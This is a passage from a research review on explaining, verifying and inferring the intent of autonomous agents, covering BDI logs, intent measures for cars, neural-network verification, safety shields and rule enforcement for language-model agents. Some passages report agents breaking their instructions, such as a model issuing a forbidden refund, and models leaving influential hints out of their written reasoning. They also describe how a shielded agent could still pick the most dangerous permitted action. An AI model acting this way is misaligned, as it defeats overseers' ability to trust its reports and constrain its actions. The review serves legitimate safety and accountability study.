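or, in words, that the aircraft turns right only if it believes the right is clear. AJPF would have returned the "known danger" case as a counterexample before the aircraft ever flew. Checking the head-on rule from the Rules of the Air would not have exposed the mistake, because plan 1 turns right every time, as that rule requires.

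The engineers could fix the program by adding "B right_clear" to the guard of plan 1. The aircraft would then climb if it believed there was traffic on the right, but this would break the head-on rule as they formalised it. A regulator would have to decide whether to allow the exception, and may not be able to read the formula or the counterexample.

A counterexample is easier to explain than a proof because it is a single run, and the same kind of software can explain it. Here the explanation would be that the aircraft believed something was approaching and there was traffic on its right, and it turned right because that plan came first. Koeman and colleagues built their log into the toolkit that AJPF uses, so connecting the log to AJPF looks feasible, though they do not report trying it.

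When a proof succeeds, there is no run to describe, so engineers have to explain what they checked and what they assumed. They might say, "We tried every combination of reports that the agent can receive. It never turned right unless it believed the right was clear. We did not check whether the radar's reports are true." Without the last sentence, a listener could easily conclude that the aircraft never turns into traffic.

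Explanations can also improve later proofs. If engineers learn from a log that the radar reported "right_clear" when another aircraft was on the right, they know they cannot rely on a proof that assumes accurate radar. A regulator who understands the proved requirement may notice that it leaves out traffic above the aircraft, which matters if the aircraft climbs.

### A design with a built-in explainer

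Luckcuck and colleagues propose a robot architecture for hazardous places. It combines a BDI agent with an "Explainer", and all the robot's information passes through these two components or is copied to them. The Explainer can therefore store the raw sensor readings alongside the beliefs the agent formed from them.

Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste. It sets off for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the Explainer can answer that the sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover is not supposed to hit obstacles. It could also display a camera image so the operator can check whether the obstacle is really there.

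An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum of waste. The Explainer would have the agent evaluate an instruction to go there without carrying it out, and report which rule prevented it. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest using these dry runs to test the agent before connecting it to a robot. A dry run covers only one instruction in one situation, so it cannot replace a proof.

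Luckcuck and colleagues present a design and two worked examples, but leave building the system to future work. They suggest using Koeman and colleagues' log to explain past actions. The dry runs would require changing the agent's reasoning cycle so that the Explainer can trigger it.

They also want the people who will rely on the explanations to help design them. An operator in an emergency may need a much shorter answer than an inspector, because reading a long one could use up the time left to act.

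### Black boxes and levels of transparency

Accident investigators can use a log to explain a decision only if the log survives the accident. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to the flight recorder in an aircraft. As Luckcuck describes it, the device records the robot's sensor inputs and internal state so that people can check its decisions after a failure. In the near miss, the internal state would show whether the agent believed the right was clear, and the sensor inputs could help show whether that belief was justified.

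A standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, IEEE 7001, sets out levels of transparency that people can test for. It has separate scales for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and experts in legal cases, because these groups need different information. The scale for users runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
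| 1 | Documents that explain how the system works, with examples |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs and circumstances |

The "why did you do that?" button would fit level 3, and the rover's dry runs are a step towards level 4. Wang and colleagues' agent, which decides when to explain, meets part of level 5's requirements. Developers can use the scales to assess an existing system or to specify what a new one must provide. A high level means that the user can get explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that the system makes good decisions.

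### Where the explanations stop

A BDI agent's log usually doesn't show why a belief was false. In Dennis and Oren's dialogues, a line of questioning ends when one side cites a perception, because perceptions come from outside the agent. The aircraft can report that it received "right_clear" from the radar software, but its plans don't show why the radar software was wrong.

Storing the raw readings helps if someone can interpret them. If the aircraft uses a neural network to spot traffic in camera images, investigators can look at the stored image and see that the network missed a plane. But they still won't know whether the clouds, the angle or the plane's colour caused the miss, so they can't tell which other planes the network would miss.

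A log also doesn't show why the designers wrote a rule. It shows that plan 1 comes before plan 2, but the programmer may have chosen that order by mistake, or may have believed that the Rules of the Air require a right turn in all circumstances. Design documents and interviews are more likely to reveal the reason.

Explanations in terms of preferences can make a programming mistake look like a deliberate choice. Winikoff's software infers a preference whenever the agent could have taken either of two branches, unless the tree gives them a fixed order. If the programmers described turning right and climbing as a free choice, the software would explain the second near miss by reporting that the agent prefers turning right to climbing. A listener might assume that someone had weighed the two options and not realize that a programmer had typed two lines in the wrong order.

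The length of the logs is a more practical problem. Koeman and colleagues print part of a search robot's log in which seven consecutive entries record little except that the robot adopted the goal of holding rubble. A flight would produce a huge number of such entries. Shorter explanations are easier to read, but someone has to decide what to leave out, and the software may omit the belief that would have revealed the mistake. In the "known danger" case, the button's answer would not mention the traffic, because plan 1 has no condition about it.

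### Trust without better judgement

Ideally, an explanation would make people trust a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. None of the three studies of BDI agents tested whether explanations help people spot a bad decision. In Winikoff's study, contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones but improved people's sense of understanding in only one of six scenarios.

Experiments with other kinds of systems raise the concern that explanations may gain people's trust without informing them. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had 30 people use a program that recommended food. Some received real explanations, some explanations that contained no information, and some no explanation. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones.

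In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues measured people's decisions as well as their trust. Participants classified product reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, with suggestions from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The suggestions improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

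Winikoff cites a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. But people who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss, which is much closer to what an investigator has to do.

In a similar experiment with the unmanned aircraft, researchers could show some participants the program with the faulty plans and others a corrected version, explain the same near miss to both groups, and count how many people in each group say the program needs changing.

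## How can intent be judged when none is written in the code?

Investigators can read a BDI agent's intentions from its log, but many autonomous systems don't store intentions. Some cars learn to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error by collecting rewards. Such a car may contain only a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation. If it hits a pedestrian, its memory holds no record of whether it intended to.

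Courts can't observe a person's intent directly either, so they infer it from conduct. Two overlapping groups of researchers have used verification tools to infer the intent of autonomous systems more exactly after harm has occurred. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) compares what a car did with the best and worst it could have done. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) analyses the car's program to find out what it would have decided in other situations.

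### Measuring control and effort

Cano Córdoba and colleagues model the car's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The event under investigation, such as a collision, is a set of states in this model. From any state, a probabilistic model checker can calculate three probabilities:

- *P*ₘₐₓ, the probability of a collision under the policy most likely to cause one
- *P*ₘᵢₙ, the probability under the policy least likely to cause one
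- *P*, the probability under the car's actual policy

Two measures follow:

scope of agency = *P*ₘₐₓ − *P*ₘᵢₙ

intention quotient = (*P* − *P*ₘᵢₙ) / (*P*ₘₐₓ − *P*ₘᵢₙ)

The scope of agency is how much the car's choices could affect whether the collision happens. The intention quotient is where the car's policy falls within that range. It is 0 for a car that avoids the collision as well as any car could, and 1 for a car that does as much as possible to bring it about.

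Suppose a car is approaching a crossing on a dry road, where *P*ₘᵢₙ is 0.1, *P*ₘₐₓ is 0.8 and *P* is 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.7 and the quotient is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A moment later the car is on ice, where *P*ₘᵢₙ is 0.90, *P*ₘₐₓ is 0.95 and *P* is 0.91. The quotient falls to 0.2, but this is weak evidence about the car, because even the most careful driver would probably hit the pedestrian.

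Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore judge a whole sequence of states by averaging the quotients, weighted by scope of agency. For these two moments, the weighted average is (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.2)/0.75, or about 0.81, whereas a simple average would be 0.53. The scope of agency for the sequence is a simple average, here 0.375.

Someone must then set three thresholds. In their case study, the researchers require an average scope of at least 0.5 before reaching any verdict. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases, including the car on ice, the evidence is insufficient.

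In principle, a perfectly informed car that was trying to hit someone would have a quotient of 1. According to Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a real car with the same aim might have a lower quotient because its training ended too early, it was balancing several goals, or its developers trained it in a model that differs from the real road.

### A pedestrian behind a truck

In the case study, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck had blocked the view. The model has about 120,000 states. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast, with a top speed of 5 m/s. The pedestrian moves partly at random, but tends to use the crosswalk and keep clear of the car.

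The quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency was 0.18 for the actual sequence of events. The car had behaved much like one trying to hit the pedestrian, but no other behaviour would have changed the odds much, so this was not enough for a verdict.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then generated counterfactual scenarios. They kept the movements of the car and the pedestrian and changed the circumstances: which stretch of road was slippery and how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck blocked the view. They added these scenarios five at a time and averaged over the whole set, including the original:

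| Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the actual events) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 scenarios, both figures reached their thresholds, so the analysis found evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. It took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

The researchers repeated the analysis with two other cars. The 2025 thesis describes how each of the three was designed, so the verdicts can be compared with the truth:

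| Design of the car | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

(The first car's figures differ slightly from the earlier ones, which are averages over five runs.)

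The three cars were almost impossible to tell apart in the original sequence, but a single scenario with a large scope of agency separated them clearly. For the car that ignored the pedestrian, the quotient settled near 0.53, and the researchers stopped at their limit of 100 scenarios. Cano Córdoba regards a middling quotient like this as a sign of recklessness or negligence. A car trying to hit the pedestrian waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, whereas a reckless car drives the same way wherever the pedestrian is.

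This demonstration uses a toy example, with a handmade crash and cars designed to differ. Cano Córdoba says a more thorough validation would compare the quotients with people's judgements of what each car intended. The printed definition of a collision also seems to contain a mistake. It counts any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it, which would include a pedestrian directly ahead but 50 metres away. The "or" should presumably be "and".

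The thesis also proposes a test of commitment, which the case study does not use. A car is committed to a collision if, from some moment on, its quotient stays high while the collision is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. A car that steered towards a pedestrian and braked too late would still count as committed.

### When a mistake looks like intent

The quotient is based on a car's behavior and doesn't account for its beliefs. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car whose cameras confuse 30 and 80 on speed limit signs. The car accelerates to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30, which counts as evidence of intentional speeding even though it is only trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba argues that the result is still useful, because a systematic fault like this is equivalent to deliberate speeding for other road users.

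That is true of the danger, but not of the remedy or the blame. The manufacturer could fix this car by retraining its vision system, and a court would probably consider the speeding negligent. Incompetence can also conceal intent, because a car that tried to hit pedestrians but steered badly would have a low quotient.

The quotient also does not separate aims from side effects. Suppose the delivery robot pushes through a doorway to arrive on time and knocks over the person standing there. Pushing makes the fall certain and waiting prevents it, so *P*ₘᵢₙ is 0 while *P*ₘₐₓ and *P* are both 1. The scope of agency and the quotient are then both 1, the strongest possible evidence of intent. Yet under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the robot does not intend the fall.

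Counterfactual scenarios could help investigators judge intent. If the doorway were wider, this robot would go around the person, but a robot trying to knock people over would not. However, the final quotient is an average, so the verdict would depend on how many scenarios with wide doorways the investigators included.

The quotient also depends on which policies the car is compared with. Suppose *P* is 0.7 and *P*ₘₐₓ is 0.8. If the safest policy in the comparison still has a 0.6 probability of a collision, the quotient is 0.5. If the comparison also includes a car that never moves, *P*ₘᵢₙ falls to 0 and the quotient rises to 0.875. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore exclude cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. This seems fair, but in a real case the two sides would probably argue about which policies to exclude.

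They would also argue about the thresholds. Cano Córdoba suggests adapting these to the standard of proof, which is stricter in criminal trials than in most civil ones. But the quotient is not the probability that the car intended the collision, so a threshold of 0.5 does not mean "more likely than not". At that threshold, the method would have found evidence of intent in the car that ignored the pedestrian.

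All of these figures also require an accurate model of the environment, including how pedestrians move and how cars skid. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is often unavailable.

### Questioning the program

Judson and colleagues' tool, soid, uses the car's program and logs instead of a model of the environment. The logs record the situation as the car perceived it. A human investigator picks the critical moment from them and asks what the program would have decided if its inputs had been different.

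The tool begins with symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of particular values. For example, instead of a turn signal set to "right", it uses a symbol *s* that could stand for any signal. Wherever the program branches, the tool records what must be true of *s* for the run to take each branch. This produces a list of possible paths through the program, each with its conditions and the decision it leads to.

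The tool then passes these conditions to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist. If the investigator asks whether any signal would have kept the car stationary, the solver searches for a value of *s* on a path that ends with the car stationary.

Investigators can ask what the car did, what it *might* have done and what it *would* have done. Let *φ* describe a family of situations, Π the program's logic and *β* a decision:

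| Question | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Might the car have done *β*? | At least one set of values satisfies *φ* ∧ Π ∧ *β* |
| Would the car have done *β*? | *φ* ∧ Π ⇒ *β* holds for every set of values |

For both counterfactual questions, the tool excludes the situation that actually occurred. A "yes" to a "would" question proves the claim for every situation in the family. When the answer to a "might" question is yes, or to a "would" question is no, the solver gives an example, which may suggest what to ask next.

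The surroundings stay fixed while the program makes its decision, so the tool can establish that a car would have pulled out, but not that it would have crashed.

### Three cars at a junction

In the main example, a car approaches a junction where another car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. The first car pulls out, the other goes straight on, and they collide. The first car is at fault, but there are at least three possible explanations for what it did. It may have been driving reasonably, relying on the signal as many people do. It may have pulled out to avoid waiting, regardless of the risk. Or it may have been looking for a chance to crash, perhaps as part of an insurance fraud.

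All three cars would have done the same thing at that junction. Judson and colleagues distinguish them with two counterfactual questions:

| | Might a different turn signal have kept the car stationary? | If it had arrived first, and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes |

The reasonable car pulled out because of the signal. The impatient car and the crash-seeking car would have pulled out regardless. But if the crash-seeking car had arrived first, it would have waited in order to lure the other car into its path.

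To test this, Judson and colleagues trained three versions of a simulated car by reinforcement learning. Training penalised the reasonable car heavily for crashing and rewarded it for speed. It rewarded the impatient car only for speed, and the crash-seeking car mostly for crashes. All three ran the same surrounding code. The tool gave these answers, with average times:

| Would the car always have moved? | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking | Time |
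|---|---|---|---|---|
| With any turn signal on the other car | No | Yes | Yes | About 8 seconds |
| The same, with a third car outside the junction | No | Yes | Yes | About 17 seconds |
| With any signal, and the other car anywhere along a short stretch of road | No | Yes | No | 166 to 220 seconds |

Together, the answers distinguish the three cars. However, the query that varies the other car's position also varies the turn signal, so it includes the situations in which the reasonable car had already stayed put. It therefore cannot show whether the reasonable car would have gone ahead after arriving first, as the example predicts.

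Adding the third car roughly doubled the time but did not change the number of paths. Allowing a range of positions raised the number of paths from 3 to 19 and multiplied the time by 20 to 30. This could be a serious limitation, since real driving programs depend on many such measurements.

The investigator also has to ask enough questions. Suppose a programmer had accidentally reversed the right-of-way rule, so that a car goes when it should give way and waits when it should go. This car would still have gone if the signal had been different, and it would have waited if it had arrived first. The crash-seeking car would have done the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, the investigator could ask whether the car would still drive forward if the other car were directly in front of it.

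### A fault outside the model

The same tool can show that a harmful decision came from an ordinary bug. Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to classify people's health risk from data that included their body mass index (BMI). The program around it calculated BMI as weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, but the measurements it received were in pounds and inches.

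Someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall has a BMI of about 36, but this program would calculate 0.05. In the researchers' test case, it wrongly classified a person as low risk. They asked whether any weight would have made the program classify the same person as high risk, and soid took about four seconds to find that one would.

The example weight supplied by the solver could reveal the bug. For someone 70 inches tall, this program would calculate a BMI of 30 only at a weight of 147,000 pounds. Judson and colleagues analyse the whole program because an investigator who examined only the decision tree would find nothing wrong with it.

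The tool could also help with the misread speed limit signs. If the logs show that the driving program received a limit of 80, an investigator can ask what it would have done with a limit of 30. If it would have driven at 30, the fault lies in the part that reads the signs. This works only if that part is separate enough for its output to appear in the logs.

Investigators also need genuine logs and the program that was running at the time. A dishonest manufacturer could hand over a cleaner version of the program, or hide code that changes the car's behaviour during an inspection. Judson and colleagues suggest tamper-resistant logging and cryptographic evidence of which program ran. Their tool currently requires a deterministic program.

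### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues provide a test that handles side effects better than the quotient does. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent had been acting at least partly to cause that outcome.

The test gives the right answer for the delivery robot. If the person were going to fall whatever the robot did, pushing through would still score higher than waiting. The robot would keep the same policy, so it was not pushing through to make the person fall.

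Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test agrees with their definition of intention, which depends on what the agent values. Part of their argument is that guaranteeing an outcome a policy would have produced anyway does not change what that policy is worth. If the agent did not intend the outcome, its original policy would still be worth more than the alternative and it would have no reason to switch, so an agent that does switch must have intended the outcome.

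The proof assumes that the agent always adopts the best policy for its circumstances, and that it switches to the alternative policy when the two are equally good. A badly trained car may not meet either assumption. A trained policy also cannot respond to a guarantee that its inputs do not reveal, so testers might have to retrain the car in an environment where the guarantee holds and compare the new policy with the original.

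Most agents have several goals, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Cano Córdoba lists conflicting intentions as a subject for future work. On related problems, *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent's current action by the situation it is bringing about, and *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) outlines a plan to infer from observed behaviour which of several intentions an agent prioritises. For the delivery robot, the latter could mean showing how many minutes of delay it would accept to avoid knocking someone over.

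### From evidence to a verdict

Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." They argue that the law can grade harm caused by machines in a similar way without deciding whether machines have minds. A court judges a person's intent by asking whether the facts are consistent with a purpose, and it could ask the same about a program.

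A human still has to give the verdict. The quotient and the answers from soid are evidence about the car, but whoever built or operated it is usually held responsible for the harm. Judson and colleagues leave open how a court should weigh a program's apparent intent against documents showing that its developers meant no harm.

The crash-seeking car's training rewarded crashes. A fraudster might do that deliberately, but a careless engineer could do it by typing a plus sign instead of a minus. The trained cars could be identical, and soid would then give the same answers about both. To find out which had happened, investigators would need the training code, its revision history and the engineers' messages.

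## Do the guarantees extend to neural networks and language-model agents?

The model checker AJPF can check the cruise control's requirement, □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe), because the agent stores its beliefs, and "safe" is either among them or not. A neural network trained to drive has no such store. It uses a large set of numbers adjusted by training, called weights, to turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as a pedal position, mostly by multiplying and adding. Along the way it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Some pattern of activations may correspond to a person being ahead, but nobody defined or named that pattern, so someone writing a specification has nothing to put after the operators B and I.

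The operator A still applies, because a car's actions are visible from outside. The intention quotient and soid also rely on visible actions, since they infer intent from what a system did or would have done. Proofs about neural networks are likewise limited to inputs and outputs.

### Bounding what a network can output

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual statement of the problem. Given a network Φ, a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of unsafe outputs, the verifier tries to show that

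for every *x* in *X*, Φ(*x*) is not in *S*.

A toy example is a network that steers a robot back to the middle of a corridor. The network's input *x* is the robot's position relative to the centre line, from −1 metre (far left) to 1 metre (far right). The network calculates two intermediate numbers, *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), and outputs how sharply to steer, 20*h*₁ + 20*h*₂ degrees. It must never steer by more than 30 degrees.

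A verifier can start by working out the range of each number. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 40. This range is too loose to prove the requirement because it allows *h*₁ and *h*₂ to both be 1, which would put the robot on both sides of the corridor at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, then *h*₂ is 0 and the output is at most 20. If *x* is at most 0, then *h*₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 20. This proves the requirement for all infinitely many positions. If the limit were 15 degrees, the verifier could return *x* = 1 as a counterexample.

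Each unit of the form max(0, ...) can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers calculate tighter ranges and split only where they have to, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

The proof covers the steering command, but not the robot's true position or why it steers. Still, such a proof resembles a decision guarantee when the inputs have clear meanings. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the situation and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. An engineer can require that the network never give certain advice when another aircraft is reported in a certain place. This is close to requiring that an aircraft turn right only if it believes the right is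 clear, except that the requirement uses reported numbers instead of beliefs and has no counterpart to an intention.

Requirements are harder to write for images, because nobody can describe "every image with a pedestrian in it" as a set of ranges for pixel values. Engineers usually verify robustness instead, which means proving that the network gives a particular photograph the same label if every pixel changes by no more than some small amount. This proof doesn't show whether the label is correct.

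One alternative is to attach a second network that generates the input image. For an aircraft steering along a taxiway, researchers connected the steering network to an image generator whose inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They could then write requirements in terms of position and heading. The resulting proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

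### What verifiers managed in 2026

Both of these test cases come from an annual contest for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million.

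The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Two researchers had built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The network with 138 million weights classifies photographs, and some of its 18 verification problems allow only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had fewer than 80,000 weights each because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

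A verifier can also prove a network robust only if the network is robust. One of the contest's image classifiers, trained specially to be robust, labels 83.5% of test images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% are labelled correctly and would keep their labels under any change of up to 2 steps on the 255-step colour scale. For another 6.6%, it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an early prototype. They can detect a false claim of proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so they may have missed some. Ladner and colleagues want future contestants to supply proofs that a separate program can check. They also point out that many verifiers model networks as using exact arithmetic, but the networks run on rounded numbers, so a borderline result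 can fail to hold in practice.

### From pictures to sentences

The contest includes one test case about language. Its networks classify sentences put to a chatbot, for example to detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers write many rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all of their lists, and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The classifier is tiny, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

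Verifying a language model itself is much harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that small changes to the input of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, don't change its choice of next word or part of a word. At one size of change, the method certified 54% of the 50 inputs tested using a safety margin of 1.5, but some certificates at that margin turned out to be unsound. Raising the margin to 2 removed the unsound certificates from the tests and lowered the rate to 40%. These certificates are weaker than the proof about the corridor robot because tests determined how large the margin had to be.

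An engineer may want a guarantee that covers every possible text, not just small changes to one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may then have to try every input up to the chosen length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and parts of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. A verifier can cover that many inputs only if they follow some pattern that it can reason about as a whole.

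Even a complete proof of this kind would only establish limits on which words a model produces. To prove that the model never knowingly gives harmful advice, someone would first have to specify which of its activations count as knowing that the advice is harmful.

### Keeping the decisions in readable code

One workaround is to use explicit rules in the top layer and neural networks below it. Luckcuck compares choosing a method for a task to choosing a person for it, because both raise the questions of how anyone can check the decisions and how far we can trust the check. The rest of the design can then limit the damage when a network makes a mistake.

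With a BDI agent on top of the networks, the rule against knowingly choosing harm regains its full meaning, because the agent has beliefs and intentions to inspect. No other workaround guarantees anything about intent, but this guarantee covers only the agent's choices, not the networks beneath it.

A proof about the agent covers less when neural networks make more of the choices that can harm people. Suppose the delivery robot's agent decides to go through a doorway, and a learned controller decides how close to pass to the people standing there. If training rewarded the controller only for speed, the robot may brush against them. The agent's record would show a harmless intention to go through a doorway it believed was clear enough, and the proof about the agent would still hold.

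Explicit rules also take a lot of work to write, and some problems are hard to express as rules. These are major reasons developers use learned systems for high-level decisions too.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield lets the learned system choose actions but checks each one before it takes effect and replaces it if it is too dangerous. Cano Córdoba built one to keep a simulated self-driving car from hitting pedestrians in a car park. A program trained by reinforcement learning controls the car's pedals.

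The shield uses a Markov decision process that describes the car and one pedestrian. For each state *s* and action *a*, a probabilistic model checker calculates the best chance of avoiding a collision over the next few steps if the car begins with *a*. The shield permits *a* if

best chance of avoiding a collision after *a* ≥ *λ* × best chance from *s* with any action

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.9. If the car could avoid a collision with probability 0.99, the shield blocks any action that would reduce this below 0.891. But if the car is already in trouble and its best chance is 0.5, the shield permits an action that reduces it to 0.45. The guarantee is relative to how safe the car could still be, which Cano Córdoba concedes is not intuitive.

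To build the car's half of the model, he ran a detailed simulation of a real vehicle many times at different speeds and pedal settings and counted the results. Pedestrians move at random, with children more erratic than adults and elderly people less erratic. They have no momentum in the model, so one walking left may be walking right a moment later.

He compared the shield with an ordinary automatic emergency brake in 20 random arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds:

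| Average over the runs | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk, or change in acceleration (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The shield kept about the same distance from pedestrians and gave a smoother ride, although the results varied a lot between runs. The thesis does not report the number of collisions, so the figures are better evidence of comfort than of safety.

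The car has a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and may take only actions that every shield permits. In principle, there may be no such action, for instance if avoiding one person requires braking and avoiding another requires accelerating. The shields' combined behaviour would then be undefined, though Cano Córdoba never saw this happen.

He also built stricter shields that allow for the worst a pedestrian or another driver could do, including while the car's information is out of date. These prevented every collision in his simulated scenes with other cars, but they also braked for dangers that never materialised, and they intervened earlier as the delay in the car's information grew.

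Both types of shield restrict a controller's actions without changing its aims. With a shield, the crash-seeking car from the insurance fraud example would still seek crashes. If the shield were probabilistic, the car could choose the most dangerous permitted action at every step, reducing safety a little more each time.

### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a customer database or a payment system, which it uses by writing commands. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a program that enforces rules about these commands. One rule for an online shop is that the agent must identify the customer by email before looking up an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

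Agent-C keeps a record of everything the agent has done with its tools. When the model writes a new command, a constraint solver checks whether adding it to the record would break the rules. If so, Agent-C discards the command and has the model try again. After too many failures, it reports an error instead of running a forbidden command.

Written instructions alone did not make the models follow the rules reliably. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its instructions said that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. On shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for that model and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks. They are now a year old, but the guarantee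 does not depend on how good the model is, because the solver checks every command.

The solver can only block actions. Some rules require the model to do something, such as close a file after opening it. If the model tries to finish without doing so, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but the file stays open. Agent-C also passes on ordinary text without checking it against the rules, so an agent could follow all of them and still lie to the customer.

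Other researchers enforce rules of this kind with different logics. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that also tracks which messages and results a command may depend on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses temporal logic to look for harmful sequences of individually harmless commands. All of these methods need someone to write the right rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that organisations usually write their policies in ordinary language, and that nobody has fully solved how to translate them into logic in a way that others can verify.

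None of these systems guarantees anything about intent. An employee's AI assistant issues the same command whether it is looking up an order to help a customer or to gather material for blackmail. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent" to mean the purpose for which an organisation deployed the agent. The software it describes summarises that purpose and checks whether the agent has departed from it. Given one run that departed from the purpose and one that did not, it scores the departing run as more suspicious about 95% of the time. This is useful for catching a travel agent's chatbot that has started doing something else, but it does not prove or test what the model was aiming at.

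### Reading beliefs out of a model

If engineers could read a language model's beliefs, they could in principle return to rules like the cruise control's. They can try to identify those beliefs by asking the model, reading the reasoning that many models write before they act, or examining the model's activations.

Written reasoning looks most like a BDI agent's log, but it is a less reliable record. The log's entries are the data the program acts on, while a model's reasoning is generated text that may leave out something that affected its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a hint added to a test question had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the result shows that the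 absence of a factor from the written reasoning is weak evidence that it didn't affect the answer.

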